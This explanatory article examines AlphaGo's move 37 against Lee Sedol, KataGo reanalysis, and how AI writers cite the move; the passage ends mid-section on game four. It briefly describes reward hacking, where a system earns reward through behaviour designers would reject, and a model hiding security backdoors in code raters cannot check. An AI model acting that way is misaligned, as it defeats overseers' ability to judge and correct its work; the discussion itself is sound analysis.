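# Move 37: when experts misjudge the actions of stronger AI systems

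## What happened when AlphaGo played move 37?

Move 37 was the 37th move in the second game of a five-game Go match between the computer program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo played it in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Google DeepMind, the AI company that built AlphaGo, had arranged the match as a public test of the program. AlphaGo placed the stone where players learn not to put one, and several experts who were watching thought it was an error, either by the program or by the people relaying its moves. AlphaGo won the game. Writers on AI have since made the move a standard example of an action that is better than its human judges realize.

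### The game and the taught rule

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who surrounds an opponent's stone captures it and takes it off the board. Each player tries to enclose more of the board than the other, and the area a player encloses is called territory. White receives some extra points because Black moves first. The rules take minutes to learn, but a typical position offers about 200 possible moves, compared with about 20 in chess, and strong players often explain a choice by saying it felt right.

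Players number the board's lines inwards from the edge. Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners, where two edges of the board already serve as walls, then along the sides, and hardest in the centre. The three outermost lines hold 192 of the 361 points. Most opening moves therefore land on the third or fourth line. A stone on the third line makes a secure claim to the side, while a stone on the fourth is slightly less secure there but has more influence over the centre.

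A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses that stone towards the edge. The opponent usually gains territory along the edge, and the player who made the hit gains strength towards the centre. Against a stone on the third line this is a fair trade, because each stone the opponent adds along that line encloses only two points beneath it. A shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line is played on the fifth, and each stone the opponent adds then encloses three points. Conventional teaching held that this gave away too much territory. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said in a 2020 interview that players learn from a very young age to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reprints the remark.

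The rule had exceptions even then. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the game, a player pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had pressed opponents down from as high as the sixth line when building a large centre. The player said Takemiya would probably approve of AlphaGo's move.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A DeepMind researcher explained AlphaGo's main parts on the English broadcast of the second game. The explanation is included in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* and appears in Coconote's transcript *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*. The first part was the policy network, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) that had learned to imitate human players, starting from 100,000 games between strong amateurs. It assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. The second part, the value network, estimated a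 position's win probability, the chance that a given player would go on to win. A tree search combined the two. It tried the moves that the policy network rated as likely, then the likely replies, and so on to a depth of 50 or 60 moves, and used the value network to assess the positions it reached. The probability that a program's network gives a move before any search is called the policy prior. A move with a low prior could still be chosen if the search kept finding that it led to good positions.

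Imitation alone would have left AlphaGo playing much like the players it imitated. To make it better than them, DeepMind had the program play against versions of itself and improved it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Reward is a number that scores what the program did. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that receives a positive number for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. In Go, the reward can be based on the result of the game alone, so that a win by half a point scores the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo therefore played to maximise its chance of winning and ignored the margin.

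An AI's overseer is the person or system that judges its actions and may reward, correct or stop them. During AlphaGo's self-play, the rules of Go provided most of the oversight by determining who won each game. The professionals who commented on the match in Seoul judged AlphaGo's moves but could not change them.

### The second game

Lee held the highest professional rank, nine dan, and had won 18 world titles. He expected to win the match 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo had played only one earlier match against a professional, beating Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Fan ranked far below Lee and afterwards became an adviser to DeepMind. AlphaGo won the first game against Lee in Seoul on 9 March. It played black in the second game. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running log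 of the match.

Lee played move 36, his eighteenth stone, at Q11 on the fourth line, staking out the right side of the board. He then went out to smoke. While he was away, AlphaGo chose P10, on the fifth line and diagonally next to Lee's stone. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who sat opposite Lee and made the program's moves on the board, placed the stone. Some early reports reverse the order of events. Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) quotes the *Korea Herald* as saying that the move drove Lee from his seat. In the documentary, Lee has already left when Huang places the stone, and people are waiting to see his face when he comes back.

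Michael Redmond, an American nine-dan professional, was explaining the game on DeepMind's English broadcast. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, a viewer recalls that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, also says that Redmond suspected a transmission error, and adds that he named P7 as the more normal move. Silver remembers Go players suspecting instead that Huang had put the stone on the wrong point. Both suspicions were sensible, because the move had to pass from the program to Huang, from Huang to the board and from the board to the commentators, and a slip at any step would have put the stone slightly out of place.

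Once it was clear that the stone had not been misplaced, the live commentators were less certain about the move than the legend suggests. In Coconote's transcript they call it very surprising, a little high and really unusual, but also exciting and original. One of them says, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move at this point." Some opinions elsewhere were harsher. A contributor to emeraldemon's thread had seen comments that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and some colleagues had laughed at the move and put it at the level of a four- or five-dan professional. This report is second-hand, and the insult is mild, since players of that rank are still very strong. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* admits to first taking it for a beginner's move, because it seemed to invite White to secure the whole right side.

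Fan Hui, a judge at the match, changed his mind most clearly. In the documentary, he says he was shocked and at first thought no human would play the move because it was bad, though he could not say why. He grew less sure the longer he looked, and came to see the stone as joining Black's scattered earlier stones into a network across the board. His accounts of both reactions come from interviews for the film, so the evidence for how quickly he changed his mind is his own memory.

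AlphaGo's builders understood the move no better than the commentators did. Marc Lanctot, a researcher at DeepMind, was watching with colleagues in the London office, where Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the game. In the account Lanctot wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Baker paused, taken aback, and said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. He then tried to work out why the program had chosen it. For the next hour or two, the group debated what the plan might be and remained unsure how the game would go. Lanctot realized how strange the move had been only later, when he saw the articles and T-shirts about it.

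After Lee returned, he took more than 12 minutes to reply, where one or two would have been normal, according to Fan Hui, a witness at the match who describes it in the documentary. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that Lee used over 15 of his remaining 95 minutes, and the post that opens *What was so great about Move 37* gives nearly 15. Lee's clock was running while he was still out of the room, which could explain the difference, since a count taken from the clock would be higher than a count of his minutes at the board. "More than 12 minutes" is the safe statement, though about 15 on the clock is plausible.

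Lee answered at P11, which blocked Black's path to the upper part of the board but left the right side less secure than it might have been. AlphaGo pushed him back two rows there in the endgame. Both players used up their two hours. Lee resigned after 211 moves and nearly five hours of play. He was only a few points behind, according to the count in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

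AlphaGo also won the third game, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth after a brilliant move of his own and a mistake by the program. AlphaGo won the fifth on 15 March, for a final score of 4–1.

### One in ten thousand

The probability usually quoted for the move came out the day after the game. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had looked through AlphaGo's files and found it was something like one in ten thousand. He said the move had been at the edge of the search until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. In its statement after the match, Google gave the same figure as the chance that a human would have played the move, and said the chance was the same for Lee's winning move in the fourth game.

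*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between humans and game-playing programs, gives a much smaller probability for both moves, close to one in ten million. This figure is almost certainly a mistake. The paper gives no calculation for it, and the number appears in a summary of a magazine article. Everyone who had seen AlphaGo's data, or had spoken to someone who had, reported one in ten thousand.

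The one-in-ten-thousand figure was a policy prior. A network that had learned to predict human moves estimated how likely a human player was to choose that point in that position. The figure was not a count from actual games. Because the network's training began with games between strong amateurs, the figure is a poor guide to what Lee or another top professional might have done. It also doesn't measure whether the move was good, which AlphaGo assessed with its search and value network.

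With 36 moves played, about 325 points were still empty, so a player placing a stone at random would have chosen P10 about once in 325 tries. The network rated the move about thirty times less likely than that. Such a low figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the probabilities for all the moves in a position must add up to one. A handful of natural moves take nearly all of that total, and hundreds of pointless moves are left with the rest. A tiny prior means that a move is unlike human play, which is also true of most blunders.

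The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul could estimate how unlikely a human was to play the move only because it had first studied human play. This complicates one popular explanation of the move. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, made for a 2019 exhibition, Fan Hui credits a program whose decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That description fits AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, better than it fits the Seoul version.

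### How the story changed afterwards

Hardly anyone said on the day that move 37 had won the game. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Lee said he was speechless and had never felt that he was leading. In the same report, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo's own estimate had favoured it from about the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean nine-dan commentator, blamed mistakes that Lee had made in overtime. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then lost ground through a few slack moves. The strongest praise for the move that day came from the Go software developer Kierulf (2016), who called it creative in *AlphaGo Don't Care* and said it made sense of an odd exchange that AlphaGo had begun at move 15.

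The stronger claims came later, and mostly from DeepMind. Silver said in 2020 that the move made a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. On the tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) called the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* and wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Analysis with stronger programs has since rated the move as good but has not found that it decided the game.

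## Was the move as strong as its reputation?

Move 37 was a good move, roughly level with the best alternatives, and it did not decide the game. Nobody could have established this in March 2016, because no player, human or machine, was clearly better than AlphaGo. Analysts have since used KataGo, a free and much stronger program, to review the game move by move.

### How to measure a move

Press and Golubev (2026) point out in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that nobody can judge a move from the current board alone, because its value depends on the continuations it allows and those it prevents. Measuring a move's strength therefore requires a judge who foresees the continuations better than the players did.

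The analyst gives the program the position before the move. The program searches ahead from the move played and from each serious alternative, and estimates how the game would end in each case. If V(m) is the estimate after move m, the loss from a move is the highest V among all the available moves minus the V of the move played. For example, if the best move would leave Black half a point ahead and the move played leaves Black a point behind, the move loses a point and a half. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which uses KataGo to build test positions, restricts the search to one candidate at a time and allows 1,000 visits (passes of the search) for each. An ordinary search would give few visits to moves with a low policy prior, so its estimates for those moves would be rough.

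V can be a win probability or an expected lead in points, and neither works in every situation. Win probability barely changes in a lopsided game, where a player with a 99% chance of winning can lose ten points and still have a 99% chance. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) describes win probability as fluctuating dramatically when the score gap is small. Earlier open programs reported only win probability, but KataGo also estimates the score, which is one reason analysts of human games adopted it.

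By definition, a move can lose value but never gain any. The estimate for a position is already based on the player to move making the best move, so playing that move leaves the estimate unchanged. On a graph of the estimates over a game, the line stays flat after even a brilliant move. If it jumps upward after a player's own move, the program's earlier estimate had not accounted for that move.

KataGo's evaluations carry authority because of its results. It belongs to the family of programs that followed AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player wins, and a human rated 3,900 would be expected to beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account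 by the online Go school Go Magic, cites estimates that the version that played Lee would have needed a head start of about three stones to play AlphaGo Zero evenly.

KataGo's evaluation of move 37 is strong evidence but not proof, because KataGo still makes mistakes. *Analyzing KataGo*, a University of Alberta thesis, matched it against an exact solver, a program that computes perfect play, on a set of endgame positions. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jinseo beat it in two games out of three with a two-stone handicap. Lantz's *go lives* describes that handicap as worth roughly one extra move at the start.

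### The verdict of a stronger program

The earliest published verdict on the move comes from AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a KataGo analysis of the whole game. It reports that KataGo would have played another exchange (a move and its reply) first, and then the same shoulder hit.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, gave a fuller assessment in an online discussion of the move. Wu is a mid-level amateur dan player who has spent years looking at computer analyses of games. A recent KataGo network, he wrote, gives the move a policy prior of about 25%, which makes it one of the network's leading candidates before any search. The evaluation changes little across move 37 or the two or three moves around it. Lee's reply was fine. Both players also had other options that were about equally good, so move 37 was not the only good move, or clearly the best one.

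Another participant in the discussion called the move very good but not optimal by the standards of current programs, and said that KataGo rates Lee's reply as the best available. "Not optimal" seems to conflict with AI Sensei's report that KataGo would play the same move. The order of play probably explains the difference. If KataGo's first choice at move 37 is the preparatory exchange, the shoulder hit is strictly its second choice at that point, even though KataGo would play it next. Wu gives no number except the 25%, but anyone can download KataGo and repeat the analysis.

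Wu says there were no critical tactics to solve around move 37, and strong players could easily see what shapes would result. The hard part was judging whether those shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Programs are at their best in smooth positions like this one, where many plausible moves offer slightly different trade-offs. They are weakest in long, sharp fights that need exact calculation, where the best humans still sometimes outcalculate them. The endgame positions in *Analyzing KataGo* tested exact play, so KataGo's failures there are weaker evidence against its judgement of move 37.

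AlphaGo's own estimates are weaker evidence. Six months after the match, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another top Chinese professional. The commentaries include the program's assessments from during play, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016). For example, DeepMind's *Challenge Match* commentary gives AlphaGo a win rate of 56% after move 26 of the fifth game. Such figures show how the program rated its position during the game, but they can't confirm that its moves were right. AlphaGo played move 37 because its own search favoured it, so a high estimate afterwards would only restate that choice, whereas a separate and stronger program can rate the move differently.

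### Why 25% and one in ten thousand are both right

KataGo's prior for the move is about 2,500 times AlphaGo's. The two figures don't conflict, because the networks learned to predict different things.

According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), AlphaGo's figure was a forecast of human play, made by a network trained on roughly thirty million positions from human games. Such a network gives a low number to a move that human players avoid, whether they avoid it because it is bad or because their teachers taught them it was bad.

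KataGo's network learned mainly from games that KataGo played against itself, training to predict which move the program's search would choose after looking ahead. Its prior is therefore closer to a guess about which move is good. The guess can be wrong, and Wu notes that the search often has to reject moves that the network rates highly but that fail tactically. Still, 25% is about eighty times the chance of picking that point at random. The other 75% went to other moves, which fits Wu's remark that several were about as good.

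The comparison also weakens the view that the move was a product of deep calculation. AlphaGo had to search to find it, but for a recent KataGo network it is an obvious candidate before any search. Wu concludes that the move rests on judgement about the whole board and that brute force would never have found it.

Human play has also changed since then. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared moves from three centuries of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose over the period, and steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. A network trained to predict the moves of today's professionals would probably assign a fifth-line shoulder hit a higher probability than one in ten thousand.

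### Did the move win the game?

Some people rate the move much more highly than KataGo does. Silver, for example, claimed that it ended up winning the game. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a theoretical paper about meaning and the physical limits of intelligence, Li (2026) writes that experts first dismissed the move as a mistake and that it was "later revealed as the decisive strategic pivot". Li does not analyze the game and, for this passage, cites only DeepMind's original AlphaGo paper, which appeared in January 2016, two months before the match.

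AlphaGo's victory can't settle how strong move 37 was. *Learning to Play* (2026) records another 174 moves after it. A finished game is an outcome check, which tests play by its result instead of an expert's impression, but it tests all 106 of AlphaGo's moves together. A player can make several poor moves and still win if the opponent makes worse ones.

Lee's winning move in the fourth game, move 78, shows that a move can turn a game without being sound. According to Go Magic, analysis with stronger programs has since shown that it should not have worked. AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after move 78 and lost because it answered badly. Move 37 was sound, but it did not change the balance of the game.

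Even a perfect move leaves the evaluation flat, so the flat evaluation across move 37 shows only that the move was not a mistake. A decisive move must also be clearly better than every alternative. Wu observed that other moves were about equally good, so move 37 was not decisive.

The course of the whole game supports the same conclusion. White received 7.5 extra points, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which profiles the game with KataGo, puts Black's chance of winning at about 40% before the first stone. If the evaluations are accurate, White's mistakes must have raised that chance to a win, since good moves by Black only hold the estimate steady. This agrees with what Yoo and Redmond said on the day. It also fits the report in the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo became confident at about the midway point, some seventy moves after move 37.

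The territory AlphaGo gained around move 37 is weak evidence that the move won the game. Kierulf noted on the day that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area of the shoulder hit, and Lee was only a few points behind when he resigned, so AlphaGo would have lost without those ten points. But if AlphaGo hadn't played move 37, it would have played another move there or elsewhere, and that move would have earned points too. Only the difference between the two moves affects the result, and KataGo's estimate of that difference was close to zero. Hassabis's observation that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred moves later is weak evidence for a similar reason. AlphaGo chose all its later moves with the stone already on the board, so it could choose moves that made the stone useful.

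The move may have helped AlphaGo indirectly, by using up Lee's time. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, and he later made mistakes when he was short of time. If the lost minutes contributed to those mistakes, the surprise helped AlphaGo, but an equally surprising bad move could have done the same.

Silver's other statements in the 2020 interview, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, hold up better. He said that people had not anticipated the idea, that it has become part of Go knowledge, and that people now think it reasonable, which is close to KataGo's assessment.

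### Novelty, strength and decisiveness

Move 37 has a reputation for being novel, strong and decisive, but a move can have one of these properties without the others. Novelty depends on what people were playing at the time, strength on how the move compares with the others available in the position, and decisiveness on how it affects the result. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a 2025 study of chess, calls move 37 "an exceptionally strong, novel idea". The novelty is well supported, at least for that position in 2016, but "exceptionally strong" is an overstatement because several other moves had about the same value.

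Researchers who study human Go measure novelty and quality separately. *Computers and chess masters* reviews work by Shin and colleagues, who found that after strong Go programs arrived, increases in novelty went together with better decisions. This is a tendency across many games, so it doesn't show that any particular new move is good. A move can also lose its novelty without becoming any weaker in its original position. *Language Has Two Parameters* suggests that, as fifth-line ideas become ordinary professional practice, future viewers may see Move 37 as only a strategic move, though it shocked the audience in 2016.

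Writers usually cite move 37 as an example of an action that competent experts examined and called wrong, but that later proved sound. Strength matters most for this purpose, though the move only has to be sound, not the best on the board. It doesn't need to have decided the game, though that would make the story more dramatic. The example also requires that experts misjudged the move. Some did, most notably Fan Hui, while others reserved judgement. The move's novelty helps explain the error, because it broke a rule the experts had learned as children.

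The bolder claim that AlphaGo found a move far better than any human would have played requires a large gap in strength between move 37 and the ordinary moves. KataGo's analysis shows no such gap. If someone with authority over AlphaGo had forbidden move 37, the program could have played the best alternative and been in almost as good a position.

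## What is the move used to show in writing about AI?

Writers on AI cite move 37 in support of at least four claims:

- People cannot predict the actions of a system stronger than they are.
- People cannot judge those actions even after seeing them.
- Reinforcement learning finds actions that a system trained to imitate experts would miss.
- Surprising output from a strong AI system deserves the benefit of the doubt.

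None of these claims implies the others. An output can be hard to predict but easy to judge, as when a machine-checked proof takes a route no mathematician expected but is undoubtedly correct. The game in Seoul is reasonable evidence for some of the claims and almost no evidence for others, which is easy to miss because writers often make two or three of the claims at once.

### From news story to shorthand

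At first the press mostly asked whether the move was creative. Canaan and colleagues summarize two articles. Wired compared the move with Lee's winning move in the fourth game and raised some worries about jobs and control, but concluded that people and machines would complement each other. The Washington Post asked several experts about creativity. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos thought the move was creative, while others credited clever programming. People concerned with AI risk were more interested in how the professional players reacted. In a 2016 essay that the Future of Life Institute republished, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, discussed the professionals' habit of taking AlphaGo's moves for mistakes.

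The example then spread to other kinds of writing. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, used it to argue that experts would distrust superhuman strategies. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, used it in a forecast of superintelligence, and Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, used it in an article on military command. By 2026 it had reached theories of meaning, where *Language Has Two Parameters* treats the move as a boundary case, a wordless event whose meaning changed for the people who watched it.

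Some details of the story changed in retelling. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a survey of language models that work through problems step by step, describes a move that observers first took for a mistake, but places it in a match played by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that came after AlphaGo and learned without any human games.

### Karpathy's definition

In January 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made "Move 37" his word of the day in a post on X. He used the term for cases where an AI trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, discovers actions that are new, surprising and brilliant in ways even human experts don't see. He called this a magical and slightly unnerving emergent phenomenon, meaning roughly that it arises from training without anyone designing it. He said that only large-scale reinforcement learning can achieve it and that imitating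 experts cannot. He described the original move as a weird one that a human had an estimated one-in-ten-thousand chance of playing, but that was creative and brilliant in retrospect and led to a win.

The definition combines two claims. One is that experts can look at the action and fail to see its worth. The other is that training by imitation cannot produce such actions, which does not depend on who is judging them.

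A model trained by reinforcement learning might find a new proof that experts can judge easily, such as one that any graduate student can check in an hour. A reviewer may also be unable to assess work that didn't come from reinforcement learning, such as a large program written entirely by human experts. Anyone who uses Karpathy's term for a surprising result therefore needs to say whether experts misjudged the result, reinforcement learning found something new, or both.

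### Predicting a stronger player

The commentators in Seoul did not expect P10, and a few moves earlier AlphaGo had not predicted it either. *Learning to Play* quotes Fan Hui, who examined the program's data at DeepMind after the match. He found that AlphaGo had planned a different move and discovered the shoulder hit only when Lee played move 36. The gap between human and machine therefore does not fully explain the surprise, because AlphaGo ran a new search after each of Lee's moves and that search could overturn its earlier forecast.

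The one-in-ten-thousand figure is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it seems, because it was a forecast of human play. Spectators had already seen AlphaGo play some odd moves and had reason to allow for more. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. A recent KataGo network gives P10 a prior of 25%, so P10 would have been among its top few candidates.

The episode does show that strong professionals in 2016 could not foresee every move AlphaGo made. A simpler argument supports the general claim without an example. Anyone who could always predict a stronger player's next move in time to use it could play that move, and would then be just as strong. This argument rules out perfect prediction, but a weaker player might still predict many of the moves, or the result. After the first game, a spectator could sensibly have bet on AlphaGo to win the second without being able to predict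 its moves.

### Judging a move after seeing it

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the move to illustrate his prediction that superintelligent systems will outdo people in the quality of their thinking, as well as by running in huge numbers and thinking far faster. He calls Move 37 a "narrow example" of this qualitative superiority, a novel and creative behaviour "beyond human understanding". He predicts the same across many domains, including computer code that no human could understand even if the model spent decades explaining it.

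The distinction matters for Aschenbrenner's argument about safety in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. There he discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, he writes, a human rater wouldn't know whether the code contained security backdoors. He expects AI assistants to help when there is too much for the rater to check, for instance by pointing out one suspicious line. He is less hopeful when the model is working with ideas the rater doesn't know, as if it had invented quantum physics and the rater knew only Newtonian physics.

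Move 37 is a poor example of this harder case. Professionals could see the resulting shapes, and Wu noted that they lacked only a reliable sense of whether those shapes were worth having. He doubts that anyone could usefully put that sense into words, but he thinks professionals today may have a different feel for such positions after years of practice with strong programs. If he is right, people can learn to judge moves like this one even when nobody can write down the reasons.

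Research on Go players after AlphaGo supports this view. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that observing only an AI's actions may not improve human decisions much, but that observing its reasoning does seem to help. Seeing a strong move may therefore not be enough to understand it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived, as people picked up ideas from the programs and developed new ones in response. Both studies concern Go play in general, so they cannot show how well any player now understands P10.

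Li holds an extreme form of the opposite view and calls the AlphaGo episode a "primary empirical anchor" for it. In Li's theory, every thinker has a limit on how complex a step it can grasp at once, set by how much energy it can use for computation. To understand a move, a person must break it into a chain of steps that are each within the human limit. If a strategy can't be broken down this way, people can check that it worked and at best memorize its results, but they can never know why it worked.

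The argument works only if move 37 resists being broken down, which Li doesn't show. Li cites only the experts' change of mind about the move. One would expect experts to change their minds about an unfamiliar idea within hours or months, so this doesn't suggest a permanent limit. The episode does show that an expert's first verdict on an unfamiliar kind of move can be wrong.

### Will experts accept superhuman strategies?

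Andrulis and colleagues, most of whom worked at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, wrote a 2020 position paper about what happens when companies try to use AI systems stronger than human experts. The paper includes no experiment. They classify move 37 as a "superhuman disruption", an unexpected and superior result of the kind reinforcement learning had produced in Go and video games. They expected similar results in practical strategic problems and argued that lack of trust would be a main obstacle to using those results.

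Their reasoning starts with a human expert who must decide whether to delegate something important to an AI without being able to fully verify its advice. The expert often can't test the strategy in the real world, and its benefits may appear long after the decisive action, with the results looking bad in the meantime. The expert might turn to an explanation instead, but the usual methods for explaining AI decisions assume that the expert understands the problem and can recognize the right action. Move 37 is their example of a case where that assumption fails. One common method builds a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, but they thought a superhuman strategy was unlikely to survive the simplification.

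One proposal is for AI systems to explain themselves in the expert's own terms, using an approach from scenario planning. A system would show what it expects to happen, what would change under other assumptions, and how uncertain it is. More recently, Press and Golubev tried something similar for Go. They used their method of explaining moves to compare move 37 (P10) with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, which is closer to what a doubtful expert would ask about.

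The record in games only partly supports the prediction of distrust. Experts did doubt move 37, but Go players went on to study and copy the programs. Andrulis and colleagues themselves quote a leading player of the video game Dota 2 who, after losing to an AI team, said that players now pretty much just copied its style. Copying is easy in games because a player can try a strange idea the same evening and risk only losing a game. A company planning its prices or a hospital planning its wards can't check outcomes so quickly or safely, so distrust could plausibly last much longer there, but the reception of a Go move is not evidence that it would.

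### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The claim about training has better support. A network that imitated human players gave P10 a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so imitation alone would almost never have chosen it. *Language Has Two Parameters* says that the move emerged from self-play. This is partly right. Self-play had improved AlphaGo's judgement of positions, but the search during the game also contributed. The record of one move can't separate the two contributions, because that would require rerunning the same position with one part of the program switched off.

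AlphaGo Zero is much clearer evidence for reinforcement learning, because it had no human games to learn from. It beat the version that played Lee by 100 games to none. In the 2020 interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals began to study. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that the program was designed this way because relying on human experts risks imposing human limits on it. *Reasoning Language Models* mistakenly credits move 37 to AlphaZero, which never saw human games, although the program that played the move began by studying them. This mistake makes the move look like stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than it is.

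Karpathy's version of the claim goes further than the evidence from either program supports. Imitation can produce such a move if the system imitates a stronger player. KataGo's network came to rate P10 highly by imitating KataGo's own search, which plays better than the network alone. The network still learned from self-play games, so this does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, but a system can learn such moves by imitation once another system has found them. Reinforcement learning is also not the only source of surprising solutions. Dharna and colleagues point out that evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, had routinely produced results that researchers did not expect.

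They also warn, as Karpathy's definition does not, that the optimization that leads to breakthroughs also leads to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. In Go, the reward was winning under the rules, which was what DeepMind wanted. Where the reward only approximates what people want, an action no expert would have thought of may be a discovery or an exploit, and people can't tell which from its novelty alone.

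### Military advice and the benefit of the doubt

Military writers use Move 37 to discuss what a commander should do when an AI system recommends a plan that looks wrong. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls the property that makes this decision hard "unpredictable brilliance". In one of his examples, a system recommends sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. The system may have good evidence that few enemy infantry are nearby, but the commander may be unable to see that evidence. Following the plan appears to put the mission and some soldiers' lives at greater risk, but rejecting it may give up a decisive advantage.

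Simpson holds that nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan is better or worse than a conventional one, and he does not treat surprise as a reason to trust it. The commander can rely only on the system's general record, which is an imperfect guide because the system does not train against the real enemy and the enemy adapts. Simpson concludes that responsibility will move from commanders to the institutions that test and approve the system. Once commanders have confirmed that the system suits the situation, they will have little left to do except accept its advice.

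Hill and Blair, of the US Army War College and US Army Cyber Command, argue instead that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand, and that explanations may offer false comfort. They propose replacing explanations with checks between several independently developed AIs, modeled on artillery practice, in which a mission goes ahead only if separate calculations of the firing data agree. A plan would go through to the commander if the AIs agreed and would otherwise need human scrutiny.

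This would catch many ordinary errors, though systems trained on similar data might share the same mistake. It would work less well on the kind of plan Hill and Blair take move 37 to represent. If only the strongest system correctly rates a plan as good, the others will flag it, and it will go to a person who can't judge it either. No other program came close to AlphaGo's strength in March 2016, so a panel of independent Go programs might well have flagged move 37. Today's programs would probably approve it, but only because they have caught up with AlphaGo.

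The match is weak evidence about how much to trust such advice. Trust played no part in Seoul, as Simpson acknowledges, because Huang placed whatever stone the program chose. The match also does not show that rejecting strange advice is harmful. KataGo's analysis indicates that overruling the move would have barely weakened AlphaGo's position, although Simpson calls the move decisive and Hill and Blair call it strategically pivotal. How much benefit of the doubt a system gets should depend on how often its surprising actions turn out to be sound, and that frequency cannot be estimated from a single move that became famous because it was sound.

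## Which strange moves by strong programs were real mistakes?

Three days after move 37, in the only game Lee won, AlphaGo played a series of moves that looked like mistakes and were. Programs much stronger than AlphaGo have since lost to amateurs by missing dangers that a novice can learn to see. An expert who objects to a strange move doesn't yet know whether it is a good move, as move 37 was, or a real mistake.

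The table sorts some well-known cases by what experts thought of the move and by how good it was.

| | The move was good | The move was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Experts thought it good | Most of a strong program's moves, such as ordinary opening play | A rook move by the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, reportedly caused by a bug |
| Experts thought it bad | Move 37; very large bets by the poker program Libratus | AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101 in the fourth game; KataGo's neglect of stones that an opponent is surrounding |

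### Lee's wedge and AlphaGo's collapse

Lee played white in the fourth game, on 13 March 2016, and the first eleven moves repeated those of the second. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence in the centre, and then invaded it. Michael Redmond said Lee had been trying this strategy since the second game and that it had not worked until then (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). Shortly before move 78, it seemed to be failing again, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost.

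Lee then placed a stone at L11, directly between black stones at K11 and M11, a move Go players call a wedge. It threatened to cut the two black stones apart and made a crowded position much more complicated.

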